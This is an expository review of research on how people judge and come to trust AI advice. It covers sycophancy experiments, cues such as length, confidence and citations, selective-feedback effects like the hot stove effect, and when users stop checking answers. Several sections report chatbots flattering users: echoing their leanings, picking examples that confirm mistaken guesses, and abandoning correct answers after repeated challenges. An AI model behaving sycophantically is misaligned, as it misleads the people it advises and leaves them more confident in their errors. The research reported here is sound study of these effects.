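Sycophantic advice can still be better than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and splitting money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted it would move them further apart. The chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

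The echoing example helps to explain this. An AI that echoes a user half the time is right about 75% of questions, and she is right about 60% on her own, so she still gains by following it. An AI that never echoed her would have raised her accuracy to 90%, while one that always echoes her doesn't improve it at all. Consistent with this, when Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning, it no longer brought their choices significantly closer together. Participants rated this version 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale.

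*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss among novices working on technical problems. A more sycophantic chatbot moved fewer of their mistaken beliefs to neutral or correct ones than a less sycophantic one did.

Sycophancy can also leave users more confident in their mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who guesses the rule behind some examples and asks a chatbot for more. If the chatbot picks examples that fit her guess, she will become surer of it without getting any closer to the real rule. For instance, if she sees 2, 4, 6, she might guess "even numbers that go up by two" when the rule is "any increasing numbers". Examples such as 8, 10, 12 fit both rules, so she could see hundreds of them without discovering her mistake.

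This may be the greater danger in personal disputes. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. But the experiments had no group without an AI, so they don't show whether sycophantic advice left people worse off than no advice.

### Keeping one's own answer back

A user can prevent some echoing by waiting to give her answer until the AI has given its own. The AI can't copy an opinion it hasn't seen, so its agreement becomes better evidence. But if she also waits until then to form her opinion, she may copy the AI instead. Suppose she adopts its answer on half the questions and decides independently on the rest. They will again agree 79% of the time. Her accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but she can no longer use her answers as an independent check on the AI.

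She can avoid both problems by writing down her answer before she asks and leaving it out of her question. Fogliato and colleagues had participants answer first partly because Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had found that this reduces over-reliance. Answering first takes time, however, and doesn't help when she has no opinion. She may also be slower to accept a good correction once she has committed to an answer.

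People who keep their opinions from an AI may also leave out information it needs. Someone who suspects that her new glasses are giving her headaches might leave out the glasses along with her theory. She can mention that she got new glasses two weeks ago without saying that she blames them. Even mentioning the glasses can reveal her opinion, as can asking "Isn't it usually the glasses?" A chatbot with access to her earlier conversations may already have a record of what she thinks.

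She can raise her theory after the first answer. If the chatbot's answer then changes, she should look for a new fact or argument that justifies the change, because the model Naveed and Fain tested often changed its answer after repeated challenges that contained neither. She could also tell the chatbot to put accuracy before agreement. In their tests, this cut the model's agreement with users' stated views on one set of questions from 72% to 55%, although people trusted that version less. Warnings seem less promising, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

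A user can withhold her answer from the AI, but this does not remove any biases or sources they already share. If both learned from the same mislabelled photographs, they will make the same mistakes regardless of who answers first.

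## Which features of an answer do people take as signs that it is correct?

A user who has no opinion to compare an answer with can still see how long it is, how sure it sounds, and whether it gives reasons, cites sources or contradicts itself. These features can work as proxy cues for correctness only if they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones, or less common. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the share of right answers that have a feature by the share of wrong answers that have it.

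Suppose a user expects 80% of a chatbot's answers to be right, so the odds that any one answer is right are 4 to 1. When she notices a feature of an answer, she should multiply those odds by the feature's likelihood ratio, which is the share of right answers that have the feature divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. All the numbers here are invented.

| What she notices | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the answer is right |
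|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent prose | 99% | 99% | 1.0 | 80% |
| Long explanation | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 76% |
| Confident wording | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| A citation | 80% | 64% | 1.25 | 83% |
| A contradiction | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 29% |
| No contradiction | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 83% |
| A source that she opens and that supports the answer | 90% | 15% | 6.0 | 96% |

Long explanations are slightly more common among the wrong answers here, so a user who took length as a good sign would become more confident when she should become slightly less so. A contradiction is strong evidence of an error, but most wrong answers don't contradict themselves, so the absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right. She also can't multiply the likelihood ratios of features that usually occur together, as she could if they were independent. If nearly every confident answer also has a citation,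 she learns little from the citation once she has noticed the confidence.

Researchers have mostly studied how much such cues affect trust and reliance, not how well they predict correctness. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), records of real conversations show what users write next but little about what they believe or decide, so the evidence on trust comes mainly from experiments. The experiments below used answers from models released in 2024 or earlier. People's reactions to long or confident answers have probably changed less since then than the answers have, so these results are better evidence of what people trust than of which cues predict correctness in current models.

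### Length and detail

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. In their second main experiment, the models explained the same answer at three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

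Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the average chance that a participant rated the right one higher was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%, and the evidence favoured no real difference between long explanations and none.

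Steyvers and colleagues' result shows that people respond to an answer's length even when it is uninformative. Each answer in the experiment stayed the same at every length, so length could not predict correctness. In ordinary use it might, because a chatbot could write more about subjects it handles well, or more when a question is difficult.

### Explanations and fluent prose

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. (They don't, because echidnas also lay eggs.) Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT write one explanation supporting the right answer to each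 question and another supporting the wrong answer.

The first two columns of figures show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show the share of all questions they would get right, first with Theta, which was right 50% of the time, and then with an AI that was right 90% of the time, assuming they reacted to its answers in the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy with a 90% AI |
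|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When the explanations came without sources, participants rated the justification for Theta's answers at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answers were right or wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who said they would ask a follow-up question, from about two-thirds to 28%.

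An explanation can still improve a user's decisions if it persuades her to accept answers from an AI that knows more than she does. That is why explanations do better in the last column, although they don't help anyone find the 10% of answers that are wrong. The questions were also unusual, because Kim and colleagues chose ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Even without an explanation, participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones.

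Arguments were more useful to the students in Jones and colleagues' third experiment. These students could question the model, and they accepted its right answers much more often than its wrong ones.

None of these experiments varied fluency separately. Kim and colleagues think people who lack the time or knowledge to examine an explanation will judge it by superficial features such as fluency, which chatbots' explanations nearly always have. This habit may come from dealing with human writers. Mistakes throughout an accountant's letter can be a sign of carelessness, but a chatbot can write fluently about a tax rule that doesn't exist.

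### Stated certainty and doubt

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the models sounded. The models' answers began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and participants were more confident in answers that sounded surer. The researchers used all three versions for each question, so at first the wording did not show which answers were likely to be right.

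In the subset of ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressed doubt can therefore be a useful cue if developers tie it to something that predicts errors.

The models' ordinary explanations did not convey their internal confidence. Participants who read these explanations rated a right answer above a wrong one only 59% or 60% of the time, while the models' internal confidence ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) likewise found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty.

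Participants who read the ordinary explanations also overestimated the models' accuracy, but this may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected them to do as well as chatbots usually do would have overestimated their accuracy.

Recognising doubtful answers did not help participants give better answers themselves, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. Outside the experiment, they could have looked the answer up.

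In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the web. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right half the time. For one group, half of these answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with a general phrase, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". A third group saw the answers with no expressions of doubt. The researchers chose at random which answers would sound doubtful, so doubt was not a sign that an answer was wrong.

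| Group | Agreement with the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI, general doubt | 78% | 68% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | not applicable | 74% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, this significantly reduced participants' agreement with its answers and raised their accuracy. General expressions of doubt had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. Even with first-person doubt, participants did no better than people who had no AI and nearly always searched the web for themselves.

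Doubt expressed at random can prompt people to check answers, even though it doesn't show which ones are wrong. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. When the AI was wrong, doubt raised this group's accuracy from 44% to 52%. When the AI was right, accuracy fell only from 92% to 89%, perhaps because checking a right answer usually confirms it. These comparisons of right and wrong answers were exploratory.

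First-person doubt also made participants less willing to depend on the AI. Their willingness averaged 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 in the group that saw no doubt, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they believed the AI was. Most participants who saw expressions of doubt thought the AI had trouble with that question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, and people who interpret doubt this way have little reason to check the answer. People might also stop checking if they kept finding that answers expressing doubt were no worse than the others, but they would have little chance to notice this over eight questions.

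### Sources that few people open

A citation can raise trust in an answer even when nobody reads the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. The researchers' software searched the web for these sources after the chatbot had answered, so the citations could not have made the answers more accurate. Some participants instead saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

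Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. One citation raised trust about as much as five. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier research in which people trusted answers with fabricated references until they checked the references.

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Even this was a loose measure of checking, because participants only had to hold the mouse over a citation to see its web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations. Across all the answers, checking was associated with lower trust, but it is unclear whether people checked because they were already suspicious or checking made them suspicious.

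In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. In a smaller study, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher. They opened at least one link for 64% of the answers that had them, perhaps because someone was watching.

People may exaggerate how much they check the sources. In a 2024 medical experiment, participants opened links for about a third of the answers but said they had relied on their own reading of the sources for about two-thirds. Part of the gap may be due to participants who read only the list of links. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it.

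When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% for those who had none. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because the people who opened them may have been more careful anyway. Participants who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

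### Contradictions

Some wrong answers come with explanations that contradict them. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes the share about half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

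Contradictions were a good sign of error, but many participants missed or ignored them. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the contradictions occurred naturally in three particular questions, which participants may have found easier for other reasons.

A user learns little from finding no contradiction in an explanation. All 12 right explanations were consistent, but so were nine of the 12 wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. If she had thought an answer was 50% likely to be right, she should raise that only to 57%. Twelve explanations of each kind are too few for a precise estimate. A newer model might also contradict itself less often, which would leave its users with fewer clues to the errors it still made.

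A user can also look for contradictions by asking the same question twice. Suppose a chatbot always gives the right answer to 70% of two-option questions and guesses at random each time on the other 30%, so it is right 85% of the time overall. Its two answers will differ on half of the questions where it guesses, or 15% of the total, and the first answer to those questions has a 50% chance of being right. The two answers will match on the other 85% of questions. Both will be right on 77.5% of all questions, made up of the 70% it always gets right and a quarter of the 30% where it guesses. A pair of matching answers therefore has a 77.5 ÷ 85, or about 91%, chance of being right.

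This works because the chatbot's errors vary from one attempt to the next. If it has learned something false and repeats it every time, its answers will match and she won't discover the error. She should also ask the second time in a new conversation, preferably one where the chatbot has no memory of the first, because it might otherwise stay consistent with its earlier answer.

### Evidence within reach

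People check much more when the evidence is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI, a fairly small open model called Qwen2.5-14B, gave a percentage for its certainty with each verdict, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They could also open two evidence documents on the same page with a click.

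One group saw explanations of the AI's verdicts, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Across all three groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones.

Explanations did not significantly change how often participants used the AI's verdicts, but they reduced checking. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some participants used the explanations and documents together and noticed when the AI had misread the evidence.

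Participants who trusted the AI less were more likely to say they had based their decisions on the evidence (r = −0.29). One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Those who trusted it more were more likely to use its explanations (r = 0.26). Both correlations are fairly weak. Trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how often people used the evidence. Warren and colleagues measured trust at the end, so some participants may have lost trust in the AI because the evidence contradicted it.

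It is less clear whether participants who trusted the AI more also used its verdicts more. The paper reports a positive correlation across all participants (r = 0.43) but a negative one within each of the three groups. These results are unlikely to both be right, because the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they used the verdicts.

The experiment also can't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every participant had access to it. Some of the documents may have made the task easier than ordinary checking. For example, one of the two documents about windmills included a line denying that a professor had made the claim.

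Participants did not know where the documents came from, though the researchers told them to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some still looked for signs of quality, and several took statistics as a sign of a good source. Users who open a source cited by a chatbot may therefore judge the source by indirect signs too, and a source with many statistics can still be wrong.

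## What happens when users see outcomes only for some of the AI's advice?

A user who checks only the answers she doubts will see some of an AI's errors and miss others. In other situations, people learn whether advice was right only if they follow it. In both cases the feedback is selective, because the user's decisions determine which outcomes she sees.

For example, a doctor and an AI each examine a scan and judge whether the patient needs a biopsy. If the doctor orders one, the laboratory result shows whether the AI was right. If she doesn't, it may be years before anyone finds out. She therefore learns how accurate the AI is only from the patients she biopsies. When the AI recommends a biopsy and she overrules it, she gets no result that could show she was wrong.

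### The hot stove effect

People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so if something goes badly at first by chance, they may never find out that it is better than it looked. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

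Suppose a user answers 70% of questions correctly and an AI answers 80% correctly. The user starts with a Beta(3, 1) prior on the AI's accuracy, so she expects it to be right 75% of the time. She follows its advice until her estimate falls below 70%, and she sees an outcome only when she follows the advice.

| Outcomes so far | Chance | Her estimate of the AI's accuracy | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
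| Wrong | 20% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | Stops |
| Right, then wrong | 16% | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% | Stops |
| Right, then right | 64% | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% | Continues |

After two questions, 36% of such users have abandoned an advisor that is more accurate than they are. They see no more outcomes, so their estimates stop changing and they never return. The share rises to 48% after ten questions and eventually to about 55%. If they saw every outcome whether or not they followed the advice, fewer than 1% would still estimate the AI's accuracy at below 70% after 100 questions.

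Users do correct the opposite mistake of trusting the AI too much. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, users with the same starting estimate would keep seeing its errors for as long as they followed its advice, so they would all eventually stop following it.

Stopping makes sense for a user who cares only about the next question, because she expects to do better alone. But after one error, her Beta(3, 2) belief still implies a 35% chance that the AI is right more than 70% of the time. If she has hundreds of questions left, a few more tries would probably be worthwhile.

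Denrell and March show that this kind of learning is biased against risky and novel options. A risky option is more likely to begin with a bad run because its results vary more. A new tool may also do badly at first because the user hasn't yet learned how to use it.

The same thing happens with impressions of people. In Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people avoid those they dislike, but frequent contact makes bad impressions more likely to change. Likewise, an employee whose company builds an AI into its email program might overcome a bad first impression that would have led someone with a choice to stop using it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use an option less often after a bad experience but don't avoid it completely, and the bias still appears.

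The effect is weaker for users who start with more trust. If the user in the example started at Beta(8, 2), they would have only about a one in four chance of ever abandoning the AI. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on a chatbot from their first conversation, so a few visible errors might not have driven many of them away.

### A supervisor who can overrule the machine

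De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled someone in the doctor's position. A supervisor handles a series of cases, each of which either needs action, such as a biopsy, or doesn't. She and a machine each make a yes-or-no judgement. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she knows the two possible accuracy levels but not which one is the machine's. She does what seems best for the current case and never acts just to test the machine. She also has a "verification bias", meaning she updates her belief about the machine only when she acts.

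Write b for the probability she assigns to the machine being better. The model tracks the logarithm of the odds:

L = log(b ÷ (1 − b))

Each biopsy changes L by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the machine's recommendation, given the laboratory result, if the machine is better, divided by the same probability if it is worse. Without a biopsy, L stays the same. The supervisor becomes certain that the machine is better if L keeps rising, and that it is worse if L keeps falling.

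Here is an invented example of how this can go wrong. Suppose the doctor is correct for 80% of patients, while a better machine would be correct for 90% and a worse one for 70%, whether or not the patients have cancer. L rises by log(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or 0.25, when a biopsy shows that the machine was right, and falls by log(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or 1.10, when it shows that the machine was wrong. One visible error therefore outweighs four visible successes, and L tends to fall if more than about 19% of the recommendations she sees tested are wrong.

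Suppose also that 20% of patients have cancer and that the doctor orders a biopsy when she thinks the chance of cancer is at least 20%. Under this rule, when she and the machine disagree, she follows the machine if she thinks it is probably better than she is, and otherwise follows her own judgement.

Now suppose the machine really is better. Out of 100 patients, it recommends biopsies for 18 of the 20 with cancer and 8 of the 80 without. If the doctor follows it, she finds that it was wrong in 8 of her 26 biopsies, or 31%. It was right about the other 72 healthy patients, but she gets no results for them. L falls until she decides that the machine is probably worse and returns to her own judgement. She then orders biopsies for 16 patients with cancer and 16 without, and finds that the machine was right about roughly 90% of these patients. L rises again and she goes back to following the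 machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under such conditions she hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely.

A user can make the opposite mistake when most cases need action. Suppose a bank manager learns whether applicants would repay a loan only if she lends to them. Of every 100 applicants, 80 would repay, and she lends when she thinks the chance of repayment is at least 80%. She and the machine are as accurate as in the biopsy example, but this time the machine is the worse kind. It approves 56 of the 80 applicants who would repay and 6 of the 20 who wouldn't. If she follows it, only about 10% of her loans (6 of 62) go bad, and she never finds out that it turned away 24 people who would have repaid. L tends to rise, and she may become certain that the machine is better than she is. If early defaults make her go back to her own judgement,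 she will see that the machine misjudges 30% of the people she lends to, and she may then learn that it is the worse kind.

De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this supervisor with two simpler ones. In the "no-interaction" benchmark, the supervisor always follows her own judgement and only watches what the machine recommends, and she eventually learns whether it is better than her own judgement. In the "no-overriding" benchmark, she always follows the machine, and in the examples above she would conclude that the better machine was worse and the worse one better.

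The table shows what happens to a supervisor who can overrule the AI. The pattern follows from the theorems, while the percentages are calculated from the invented numbers.

| Share of cases that need action | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 33% | She hesitates forever | She learns that it is worse |
| About 33% to 65% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
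| Above about 65% | She learns that it is better | She may settle on either conclusion |

The same failures can occur if the supervisor mistrusts the machine and gives her own judgement some extra weight. But she can also keep overruling it without mistrusting it, so repeated overruling is not in itself evidence of prejudice against algorithms.

The failures depend on the verification bias. In the biopsy example, a better machine would recommend biopsies for 26 patients in 100 and a worse one for 38. A doctor who counted how many biopsies her machine recommended for 100 patients could tell which machine she had about nine times out of ten, without seeing any results.

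The model is theoretical, and no experiment seems to have tested it directly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants got AI advice without feedback. It leaves to later research experiments that show participants the right answers or how accurate the AI and their own judgements were.

The closest experimental evidence is about trusting strangers. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of other people and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. The study had 120 participants, according to the blog post *The Trust Gap*. Participants greatly underestimated how many of the people were trustworthy. Those who learned how every person behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only about the people they had trusted, or who got no feedback.

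This fits the hot stove effect, because people who refuse to trust a stranger don't learn that the stranger was trustworthy. But these participants were too distrustful to begin with. Many chatbot users start with a lot of trust, so selective feedback may affect them differently.

### Errors that never come to light

Selective feedback can also make users trust an AI too much. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers and 20 of them are wrong, but only 5 look wrong. She checks those 5, discovers the errors and counts the other 95 answers as right. She concludes that the chatbot is 95% accurate, when it is 80% accurate. In general:

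apparent accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors she notices)

If an AI gets 20% of its answers wrong and a user notices only a quarter of those errors, its accuracy will seem to her to be 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95, or 95%, when it is actually 80%. More experience only makes her surer of the 95%, because after 1,000 answers she will have found about 50 errors. If she knew that she noticed only a quarter of the errors, she could multiply the number she found by four, but to learn that, she would have to check the answers that seemed fine.

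The result depends on her counting unchecked answers as right. If she judged the chatbot only by the 5 answers she checked, she would think it was always wrong.

Selective feedback can lead to lasting distrust or lasting over-trust, depending on which belief stops the user from seeing outcomes. If she sees outcomes only when she follows the advice, she stops seeing them once she distrusts the AI, so undeserved distrust can last, while undeserved trust gets corrected. If she sees outcomes only when she checks, and checks only when she has doubts, she stops seeing them once she trusts the AI, so undeserved trust can last. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked its advice more. The extra checking would help to correct their distrust, but not the trust of people who had seen no mistakes.

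A user can also misjudge the AI while she is still seeing outcomes. She will underestimate it if she is more likely to learn of its errors than its successes, as with the biopsies, and overestimate it if she is less likely to, as with the loans and the wrong answers that looked right.

### How people fill in missing outcomes

People may fill in a missing outcome with a guess, although the examples so far have mostly treated it as adding nothing to what a user knows. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) compared learning from selective and complete feedback and found that selective feedback did not impair performance. Participants seemed to record the outcomes they had seen and also reconstruct their experience from what they knew about the task.

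*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) supported this idea in three further experiments. When participants did not see a case's outcome, they seemed to remember the case as having the outcome they thought most likely. A doctor who did this would remember a patient as healthy if she had sent him home without a biopsy. If her guesses were usually right, they would give her a more representative set of cases than her biopsies alone.

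The same habit could lead users to misjudge an AI's accuracy. A user who always keeps her own answer and remembers it as correct will count every disagreement as an error by the AI. She will underestimate an accurate AI, like the birdwatcher who thought an 80% accurate app was right only 62 times in 100. If she always accepts the AI's answer and remembers that as correct, she will put its accuracy at 100%.

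The experiments on missing outcomes weren't about AI advice, so it is uncertain whether users do this. If they do, the hot stove effect could be worse than the Beta example suggests, because a user who had abandoned the AI but still saw its advice would keep finding fault with it whenever it disagreed with her.

### Players who could see what they had missed

People can keep rejecting an AI's advice even when they see every outcome. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), students in Mainz played rock-paper-scissors against one another. In one stage, 88 of them got help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in their opponents' play. In each of 50 rounds, the player chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and kept or changed her choice. She could then see her opponent's move, so she knew how both her first choice and the algorithm's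 would have done.

Consistently following the algorithm raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%. But players rejected its advice about half the time when it differed from their first choice. They rejected advice slightly more often in the second half of the game. The table shows how often they rejected it after each kind of round, including rounds where the advice matched their first choice.

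| Result of the previous round | Rejected advice next, after following it | Rejected advice next, after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

Players who had followed the advice reacted to whether they won, drew or lost. Those who had rejected it were just as likely to reject it again after a draw as after a win. The columns differ partly because some players rejected advice more often throughout, but Gill and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they compared each player's decisions across rounds.

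Seeing the outcome of the choice they didn't make did have some effect on players. When they rejected advice that contradicted their choice and then lost, they were more likely than usual to reject advice again, unless they saw that the algorithm's move would have won. When they won, they ignored what the other choice would have done.

Missing information can't explain why these players kept rejecting the advice. Gill and colleagues think they were more tolerant of their own errors than of the algorithm's. But the advantage of following the advice was also hard to notice, at about two extra wins in 50 rounds, and players had only 12 seconds to decide. They may have had little reason to think the algorithm was better than they were.

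### Getting the missing outcomes

A user can protect herself from the hot stove effect by committing to a trial period. Suppose the users in the Beta(3, 1) example followed the AI for 20 questions before deciding whether to continue. About 9% would then estimate its accuracy at less than 70% and stop, whereas 52% would already have abandoned it without the trial. But if the AI were right only half the time, users who completed the trial would get four fewer questions right on average than they would have alone.

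She could also be slower to change her mind. A user who starts at Beta(30, 10) expects 75% accuracy, as does one who starts at Beta(3, 1), but she has only about a 9% chance of ever abandoning the AI that is right 80% of the time. However, she would take about 12 questions on average to abandon one that was right half the time, compared with about 3 for the Beta(3, 1) user. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new things but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

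For the doctor, a trial period could mean ordering biopsies against her own judgement. She could instead follow her own judgement for a while and record what the machine recommended, as in the no-interaction benchmark. If the machine was better, then with the numbers used earlier, seeing 100 patients this way would typically multiply the odds she gave to its being better by about 40. But she would also have missed two more cancers and ordered eight more needless biopsies than if she had followed the machine from the start.

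Random checks counter over-trust because they include answers that look right. If the user with 100 chatbot answers checked 20 at random, she would find four errors on average and estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 80%, although an estimate from such a small sample could easily be inaccurate. She would also spend most of her time confirming answers that were right.

In some fields, random checks are expensive or harmful. The bank manager could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the machine had rejected. With the worse machine, 24 out of every 38 of them would repay, which would show her that it was turning away good customers, but the other 14 would default. A doctor could hardly justify random biopsies, though she might learn something from later scans of patients she had sent home.

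Users could also learn from one another's outcomes, for example through ratings, but shared ratings suffer from the same problem, which Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe as a "collective hot stove effect". If a few bad early reviews put people off a new AI, fewer people will later use it and correct those reviews.

Forgone outcomes are easier to show when they become known anyway. A share price rises or falls whether or not an investor follows an AI's forecast, so her software could show her how the advice she rejected turned out. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's results suggest that this can reduce undeserved distrust. But Gill and colleagues' players still rejected good advice even though they saw forgone outcomes, and Filiz and colleagues' participants still made about half of their forecasts themselves after seeing what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. *The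 Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that feedback may leave a user's stated belief about an AI unchanged, change it too little, or change it without affecting how much she relies on the AI.

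## Does trust rise with long use when errors stay hidden?

A user who counts unchecked answers as right will trust a chatbot more the longer she uses it. If many people do this, trust should rise over months of use. This idea combines three claims: users rate their trust higher, they check answers less, and they come to rely on the AI more than its accuracy warrants. Any of these could be true without the others. A user could rate a chatbot more highly each month and still look everything up. She could also justifiably stop looking things up because the chatbot had improved.

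To show that trust ratings rise, researchers would have to ask the same people, including those who had stopped using the AI, the same questions several times. Small changes in wording can spoil the comparison. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes surveys of state transport employees before and after eight weeks with Microsoft's Copilot. Employees reported what they expected in the first survey and what they had experienced in the second, so the trust scores are not strictly comparable.

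To show that checking declines, researchers would need records of what users do on similar tasks over time, since people may exaggerate how much they check. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which sources participants visited, but only while they answered six questions. Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction because they would have had to install the extension, so even a good measure can produce an unusual sample. To show that reliance has become excessive, researchers would also need to know how often the AI was right on the users' own tasks.

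### When checking stops being worthwhile

A user who wants to keep her costs down should check an answer when:

estimated error rate × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose an office manager uses a chatbot for tax questions. Acting on a wrong answer would cost her £50, and checking an answer takes £2 worth of her time. She should check whenever she thinks more than 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Her initial belief about the chatbot's accuracy is Beta(9, 1), so she expects 10% of its answers to be wrong, and checking is worthwhile.

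Before any tax question comes up, though, she asks the chatbot many questions too trivial to be worth £2 of checking. She sees no fault in any of the answers, so she counts each one as a success. After 15 answers, her estimate of the error rate is 1 ÷ 25, or 4%. After 16, it is 1 ÷ 26, or about 3.8%, and she no longer checks answers about tax either. If 10% of the tax answers are wrong, each one she leaves unchecked costs her £5 on average, compared with £2 for a check.

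She mistakenly assumed that an answer was correct if she saw no error in it. If none of the chatbot's errors would have been visible to her, the 16 answers gave her no reason to change her estimate. If she would have noticed a quarter of the errors, seeing none was weak evidence that the chatbot was accurate. That evidence should have lowered her estimate only from 10% to about 7%, and she would have continued to check.

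More experience doesn't correct this mistake. If 10% of answers are wrong and she notices fewer than 40% of the errors, the error rate she sees will eventually settle below 4%. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that users of current AI agents typically inspect only the final result, so she may notice fewer errors when an agent works through a task in several steps.

Checks that reveal errors would prevent most of the problem. Suppose users with the same starting belief checked every answer, and found every error, until their estimate of the error rate fell below 4%. If 10% of answers were wrong, about 19% of these users would see 16 right answers in a row and stop checking. In total, about 22% would eventually stop. If users instead saw no errors and assumed that every answer was correct, they would all stop after 16 answers.

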